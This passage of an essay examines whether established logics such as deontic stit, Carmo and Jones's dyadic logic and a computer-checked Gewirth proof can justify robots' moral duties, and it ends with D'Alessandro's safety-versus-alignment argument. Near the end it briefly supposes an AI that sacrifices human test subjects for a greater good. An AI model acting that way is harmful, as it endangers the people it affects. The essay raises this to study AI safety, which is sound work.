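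Idle choices are harmless, but a choice can be idle for one question and not for another. For example, the switch to CTL\* makes little difference to duties about the future, but CTL\* cannot express that R broke a duty a second ago, because it has no past tense. Underdetermined choices are the serious problem. Making them by coin toss would avoid bias, but a pedestrian would not accept a coin toss as the reason R had no duty to brake.

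Premise 4 also has a gap, because someone can rig a verdict by choosing among established parts. In Case 1, the four rules for "ought" are all established but disagree about whether R should swerve, so a manufacturer that wants fast deliveries can pick one that favours swerving. It could answer the suspicion of rigging by publishing its choice of rule before calculating any verdicts, much as scientists preregister an analysis, but not by pointing to the rule's age.

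The argument still has some force, but how much depends on whether it is applied to the formal treatment of time and choice, the way the parts are combined, or the moral content the modeller supplies.

### The apparatus of time and choice

Premise 1 is mostly true of the tree and the choice cells. Prior wanted to know whether freedom is compatible with divine foreknowledge, and computer scientists wanted to check programs. Müller's *Introduction*, an overview of Belnap's work, places both branching histories and stit in Belnap's research on indeterminism and free action. But the separation from ethics is incomplete, since Belnap also held that every obligation is an obligation to see to something. A theory with an independent origin also need not be neutral. A theory of free action gives R alternatives at m1 unless the modeller includes R's code, and whether R had alternatives affects whether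 anyone can blame it.

The mathematical results came later than premise 2 might suggest. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, remarked that philosophers had used stit since the 1980s while its mathematics lagged behind. Others had built two proof systems after Xu's, but neither could guarantee that a proof search would end. The paper simplified Xu's axioms and proved the complexity results mentioned earlier.

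Such results are a good reason to trust the proofs but no reason to trust the verdicts, because soundness and completeness concern whether the rules match the models, not whether the models match morality. The harsh code J\* and the common-sense code O\* from the intensive-care example use the same logic, which is sound and complete whichever code the hospital adopts.

Agreement between separately built formalisms is better evidence that a framework is not arbitrary than its use of established logics. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined "computable" in very different ways, but their definitions covered exactly the same functions. This persuaded most mathematicians that the notion was not an artefact of either definition. Stit has had smaller successes of this kind, since coalition logic and ATL, which came from the study of games and programs, both translate into versions of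 stit.

Balbiani and colleagues also show that stit with two agents is exactly the *product* of S5 with itself. In a product of two modal logics, each world is a pair, and each operator varies one member of the pair while keeping the other fixed. The street grid has this structure. Each of its four boxes pairs a move by R with a move by H, and [R] keeps R's move fixed while H's varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Combining Logics* (2007) reports that Krister Segerberg and Valentin Šehtman independently introduced products in the 1970s, and that products suit reasoning about space and time.

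The agreement is weaker evidence for the independence of agents, because the formalisms that agree all assume it, although Chellas's original modal operator did not. Assuming independence also caused the problems with the two robots in a doorway and the operator's override. The framework seems well supported for agents whose simultaneous choices are independent, but the modeller has to defend its use case by case where one agent can block another.

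### What joining the parts adds

Someone might accept each logic and still object to what follows from combining them. A *fusion*, another early method described in *Combining Logics*, combines the axioms of two modal logics without adding any that connect them. Fusions often inherit completeness and decidability from their parts. In a product, by contrast, some formulas that mix the two operators become valid automatically, such as ◇₁◇₂p → ◇₂◇₁p.

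In the street example, moving along R's row and then along H's column can reach any of the four boxes, so [R][H]φ is equivalent to □φ. This agrees with the earlier result about one agent making another act. With two or more agents, Balbiani and colleagues use this equivalence to define □, so it needs no separate symbol. Neither the logic of R alone nor the logic of H alone contains this equivalence.

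Suppose there are only two possible histories. In one, an operator leaves the override off and an agent R brakes. In the other, the operator switches it on and R rolls on. A fusion of the two logics allows this model, in which the operator sees to it that R sees to it that R does not brake, although braking was possible. A product excludes it. The answer to who is responsible for R's failure to brake therefore depends on how someone joins the logics, even though both are sound.

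Joining "ought" to the rest of the logic has larger moral effects. Gerhard Schurz, whose work the encyclopedia summarises, defines a *bridge principle* as an axiom schema in which some letter occurs both inside the scope of an "ought" and outside the scope of any "ought". "Ought implies can" is one example. The definition comes from the debate over David Hume's thesis that no "ought" follows from an "is". Prior objected to the thesis with a deliberately absurd example. From the premise that the English often drink tea, it follows that either they often drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot. If that conclusion counts as ethical, an "ought" has followed from an "is". If it does not, we can use it as a premise, add that the English do *not* often drink tea, and conclude that every New Zealander ought to be shot, again without an ethical premise.

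Schurz sets such cases aside as trivial because the inference stays valid whatever one puts inside the "ought". He then proves that, among logics combining necessity and obligation, Hume's thesis holds for exactly those that need no bridge principles as axioms.

Deontic stit logic does need them. Its axiom □φ → ⊗iφ comes from the seemingly harmless condition that ideal worlds belong to the present moment. Suppose R has swerved, H has stepped aside, and a collision is now unavoidable. The axiom implies that R ought to see to it that someone will be hit. This inference is nontrivial in Schurz's sense because it fails if we replace the collision inside the "ought" with something unsettled. The weak deliberative ought removes this odd duty, but the consequences of ⊗iφ → ◇[i]φ are harder to remove. By contraposition, if the car has no action that guarantees safety, it has no duty to guarantee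 safety, which is why the car on the highway lost its duty to avoid collisions.

In lecture slides also titled *Combining Logics*, Carnielli notes that bridge principles can appear "spontaneously" when logicians combine systems, and asks how something non-analytic could arise analytically. In deontic stit, these principles arise because the modeller lets "ought" and "settled" range over the same worlds and then restricts how the ideal worlds relate to the rest. Those restrictions are substantive assumptions, even though they look like technical conditions on a diagram. Some are reasonable, since what an agent ought to do surely depends partly on what it can do. But they have to be defended on ethical grounds, because the soundness of the separate logics does not justify them.

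### The moral content

Building on established logics does least to justify the choice of values and of the rule that turns them into duties. *Session 10* introduces deontic stit by marking, at each moment, a non-empty set of histories that conform to "the given deontic standards". Someone has to supply those standards, and Horty's value function is only one proposal for doing so.

A blog post by thiagovscoelho (2026) uses what it calls the standard Horty/Belnap stit structure to defend libertarian property rights. In the post, an agent "engages" an object if it deliberatively sees to it that the object follows a certain course. Two agents cannot make one object follow incompatible courses, and the post gives the right to decide to whoever engaged the object first. The tree and the choice cells do not support this last step. Independence implies that if one agent can guarantee a course for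 the object, nobody else can guarantee an incompatible one at the same moment, but a lasting right for the first user needs a further moral argument. The same apparatus can therefore be used with Horty's utilitarian numbers or a libertarian theory of property, so the fact that it is established is no reason to prefer either.

Agreeing on the numbers does not settle the rule for "ought". Ramírez Abarca and Broersen replaced dominance with expected utility and still obtained a sound, complete and decidable logic, so metatheory gives no reason to prefer either rule. A similar choice remains among the ten readings of "ought implies can".

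Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, give an example in which the choice of rule alone changes what is permitted. A moderation program has to decide whether to remove a post containing the famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. Suppose removing the post scores 3 moral points and leaving it up scores 4. If every option with a positive score is permissible, the program may do either. Under Horty's dominance ought, leaving the post up is the only optimal action, so removing it is forbidden. Horty's rule always requires the best action, but many ethicists think that an action that is merely good enough is sometimes permissible.

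Baum and Slavkovik argue that letting people vote on the content only moves the moral choices to the design of the vote. Someone must still decide who gets a vote, how to measure people's preferences, and how to combine them, and different decisions can give the machine different duties.

### Rivals with the same credentials

Many other logics satisfy the argument's premises just as well. In *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) survey logics based on preferences between worlds, stit logics, and logics that start from an explicit list of norms, such as input/output logic. They argue that norms should be central, rather than preferences or ideal worlds, because a logic that represents only obligations cannot show which norms those obligations come from.

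Their survey also bears on premise 3. It lists fifteen challenges for deontic logic, several of which concern agency, and notes that logicians usually dismiss the old paradoxes as side effects of simplification. This means a logic can "survive" criticism because its users tolerate its problems.

Researchers in machine ethics have also used other systems. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* uses a language that combines events and times with operators for knowledge, belief and obligation. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) presents a logic for Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could will everyone to follow.

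The dyadic deontic logic of José Carmo and Andrew Jones is a particularly useful comparison. Its basic operator, O(q | p), means "given p, it ought to be that q". It also distinguishes what is potentially possible from what is still actually open, and has an *ideal* ought for the first and an *actual* ought for the second. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller chose it because it handles contrary-to-duty obligations. They criticise the 2006 robot proposal, which used Horty's stit logic, for lacking this protection. In a separate work, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2026), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, encode the logic in Isabelle and check its main theorems by computer. On some cases it disagrees sharply with stit:

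| Situation | Deontic stit | Carmo and Jones's logic |
|---|---|---|
| A collision is already unavoidable | R ought to see to it that there is one | R has no actual duty about it either way |
| Chisholm's man could still go but has decided not to | no duty to keep quiet (Bartha's version) | an actual duty to keep quiet, if the model treats the decision as fixed |
| R1 ought to save each of two patients but can save only one | a contradiction, so every action is provably permitted | no contradiction, but R1 ought to save neither |

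In the first two rows Carmo and Jones's logic arguably does better. The result in the third row is terrible, and it follows from three of the theorems that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller checked:

1. R1 ought to save the first patient. A duty persists under any condition that leaves it possible to fulfil, so given that R1 saves someone, it ought to save the first. By the same reasoning, given that R1 saves someone, it ought to save the second.
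2. A conditional duty implies an unconditional duty to make the corresponding "if … then" true. So it ought to be that if R1 saves anyone, it saves the first, and it ought to be that if R1 saves anyone, it saves the second.
3. Duties that someone can fulfil together combine into one. Since R1 cannot save both patients, the only way to fulfil both duties from step 2 is to save nobody. So R1 ought to save nobody.

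Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the logic's conditional obligations as suited to reasoning with inconsistent information. This is true in that a conflict does not produce an outright contradiction, but a robot that acted on the conclusion of step 3 would let both patients die.

The two logics imply opposite answers about unavoidable outcomes. The argument from reuse, if it worked, would show that both are non-arbitrary, so a modeller cannot use it to decide which answer to accept. Sometimes choosing a logic also commits the modeller to a position in ethics. In the wedding invitation case that Nair discusses, for example, standard deontic logic rules out actualism.

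### Proving a moral principle by computer

The choice of logic might matter less if someone could prove a moral principle from premises that nobody can reject. The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to do this in 1978 with the *Principle of Generic Consistency*, which requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as its own. In outline, Gewirth's argument is this:

1. I act for some purpose.
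2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose at all.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as good.
5. So I must claim a right to them.
6. Every other agent with purposes has the same right for the same reason.

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposed turning this argument into a formal proof to limit what advanced AI might do. Kornai hoped that a proof of Gewirth's principle would bind every rational agent, just as the impossibility of squaring the circle with ruler and compass binds every machine, whatever its goals or intelligence.

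Kornai also warned that such a proof depends on the reliability of its logic as well as on its premises. From three long-undetected errors and a generous count of published papers, Kornai estimated an error rate of at least one per million papers in mathematics and physics. The same article sets a safety target of at most one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. Kornai therefore wanted a short proof in a logic no stronger than necessary, and expected the proof to use the logic of necessity instead of deontic logic.

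Fuenmayor and Benzmüller carried out the formal proof in Carmo and Jones's deontic logic, rather than in stit or the purely non-deontic logic that Kornai expected. They extended it with David Kaplan's theory of contexts because Gewirth reasons from what "I" must accept. In Kaplan's theory, "I am here now" is true whenever someone says it, but not necessary, since the speaker could have been elsewhere. The rule that whatever is provable is necessary, which standard deontic logic and stit both allow in some form, therefore fails for the kind of validity Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use in most of the argument.

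A computer has checked the proof, and a model finder has confirmed that the premises are consistent. But Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add premises that Gewirth had left implicit. One is roughly that if something is possible, and by its meaning counts as good for an agent, then from that agent's point of view it ought to be. They call this the weakest premise they could find that would work. The argument uses it to get from "good" to "ought", but an AI could reject it. The AI could value its own freedom and deny that this creates any obligation, without contradicting itself. The proof therefore binds only agents that accept the added premise, whereas Kornai wanted a result that no rational agent could escape.

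Another premise states that someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state is no longer actually possible. This is sensible in one direction, since successful interference makes a state of affairs impossible. But it also implies that somebody must have interfered with a person's well-being if an earthquake makes it impossible.

The proof cannot simply drop the second half. In this logic, something is obligatory only if it could fail to happen, so a duty not to interfere requires that interference be possible. Without the second half, the other premises are compatible with a world in which nobody could ever interfere and the right to freedom therefore does not exist. A weaker premise, that someone could interfere, would probably be enough. This difficulty would not arise in a logic that allows duties nobody can break, such as the basic relational ought. The choice of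 logic thus affected which moral premises the proof needed.

### Keeping several logics

Not all of these differences would trouble Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, because they do not look for a single logic of ethics. They translate each logic into higher-order logic, as Meder did with stit, and can then change it by adding or removing a few sentences. They can also state bridge principles explicitly, so that readers can question them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the study of combined logics with *logical pluralism*, here the view that several logics can be legitimate and can be used together rather than treated as rivals.

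This is attractive to someone designing a code of duties. An engineer can state the duties of R1 in several logics, check in each whether R1 may end its patient's life support, and investigate any disagreement. The disagreement over the two patients would show the engineer that the code lacks a rule of priority. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller report that automatic provers exposed hidden problems in Gewirth's argument in a similar way.

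The logics are hard to compare, however. "R ought to brake" names an agent in stit, but Carmo and Jones's operators don't refer to agents, so the engineer has to translate the duty before comparing the results, and a disagreement may come from the translation. All the logics also run on the same higher-order logic and the same software, so a fault there could affect every answer. Kornai's warning still applies at that level, although computer checking makes such a fault much less likely than one in an ordinary published proof.

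Pluralism also leaves the robot without an instruction when the logics disagree. R must still brake or swerve, and a rule that picks one logic or takes a majority vote among them needs its own justification. Baum and Slavkovik raise the same difficulty about voting on values, though here the logics take the place of the voters.

### Verdicts that survive every defensible choice

A stricter test avoids picking a winner. It trusts a verdict only if the verdict survives every defensible choice of logic, rule and values.

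We can apply the test to the rules for "ought" in three versions of the street. In the last version, H may stumble on the kerb.

| | Ought-to-be, O[R] | Dominance | Maximin | Expected value | Does the duty to brake survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | swerve | no duty | brake | depends on q | no |
| Case 2 | no duty | brake | brake | brake if q < 1 | only if we reject O[R] and q = 1 |
| H may stumble | brake | brake | brake | brake | yes |

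All four rules require the same action in the last row because it is strictly better than R's other action whatever H does. Its best and worst outcomes are both better, and its expected value is higher, provided that R's choice does not influence H's. The exact numbers do not matter as long as their order within each column of the grid stays the same. A regulator could accept R's duty to brake here without choosing between the rules, which is a much better defence than the age of any one of them.

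The result in Case 2 depends on whether the rule that reduces "R ought to" to "it ought to be that R" is defensible. The gambling problem is a good reason to exclude this rule. Without it, and if R can never be certain that H will stay put, the duty to brake also holds in Case 2.

The result therefore depends heavily on which choices count as "defensible". If the list of choices is too generous, one eccentric rule can block almost every duty. A list that is too narrow brings back the worry about rigging, because its author can produce any verdict by leaving out the rules that would contradict it. Publishing the list in advance, with reasons for each exclusion, would help, but people will still argue about the reasons.

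Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. All four rules use the same values, so if those values leave out the risk to a cyclist behind H, the verdicts will agree and may all be wrong. The values need to vary as well as the rules. For the two intensive-care robots, that would mean checking whether a duty holds under both the utilitarian ranking and the ranking by harm. R1's duty to maintain life support fails this test because the utilitarian ranking reverses it. A hospital that wants to keep the duty has to reject that ranking on moral grounds.

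Finally, the test is often inconclusive, as in Case 1. The lack of a surviving duty doesn't make an action permissible, because one of the defensible rules may forbid it. A cautious designer could have R brake whenever the rules disagree. That policy is reasonable for a delivery robot, but adopting it is a further moral choice, and it might be wrong for an ambulance.

### A well-formalised code can still be unsafe

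D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI might still be dangerous even if it followed a code of duties that passed all these tests. The argument concerns deontology, the family of moral theories based on duties and constraints rather than good consequences. Deontology looks promising for AI partly because logicians have developed formal systems for it, and partly because many versions contain strong rules against harming people. D'Alessandro accepts both advantages but denies that they make an AI safe.

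The argument depends on separating moral alignment from safety. An AI is *morally aligned* if plausible moral rules largely guide its behavior and it can apply them to almost any action. It is *safe* if it does not unduly harm or endanger people. A rude and dishonest chatbot may still be safe if only a few researchers can access it. A consequentialist AI that sacrifices human test subjects for a greater benefit is unsafe, even though it may follow its moral theory perfectly. D'Alessandro argues that several standard versions of deontology also carry risks.

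When the two properties conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic, D'Alessandro would put safety first. One reason is that people can usually reverse a safety measure, whereas human extinction is permanent. Another is that we could never be sure an AI was following the correct morality. We would have to be confident that the rules are right, that training instilled them, that the AI applies them correctly, and that its shortcuts are accurate when it cannot apply them directly. If we were 95% confident of each, and the four were independent, we would be only about 81% confident of them all. A formal proof mainly helps show that the AI applies the rules correctly. An established logic does little to show that the rules themselves are right, which is where a mistake could do the most damage.

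D'Alessandro gives safety priority over morality for risks such as extinction, but does not claim that safety always outweighs morality, and leaves open whether it would be wrong to build an AI that kills five people while perfecting a technology that dramatically improves human life. A modeller who accepts this priority should check separately whether a machine's behaviour could lead to an outcome such as extinction, even after proving that the machine fulfils every duty in its code.
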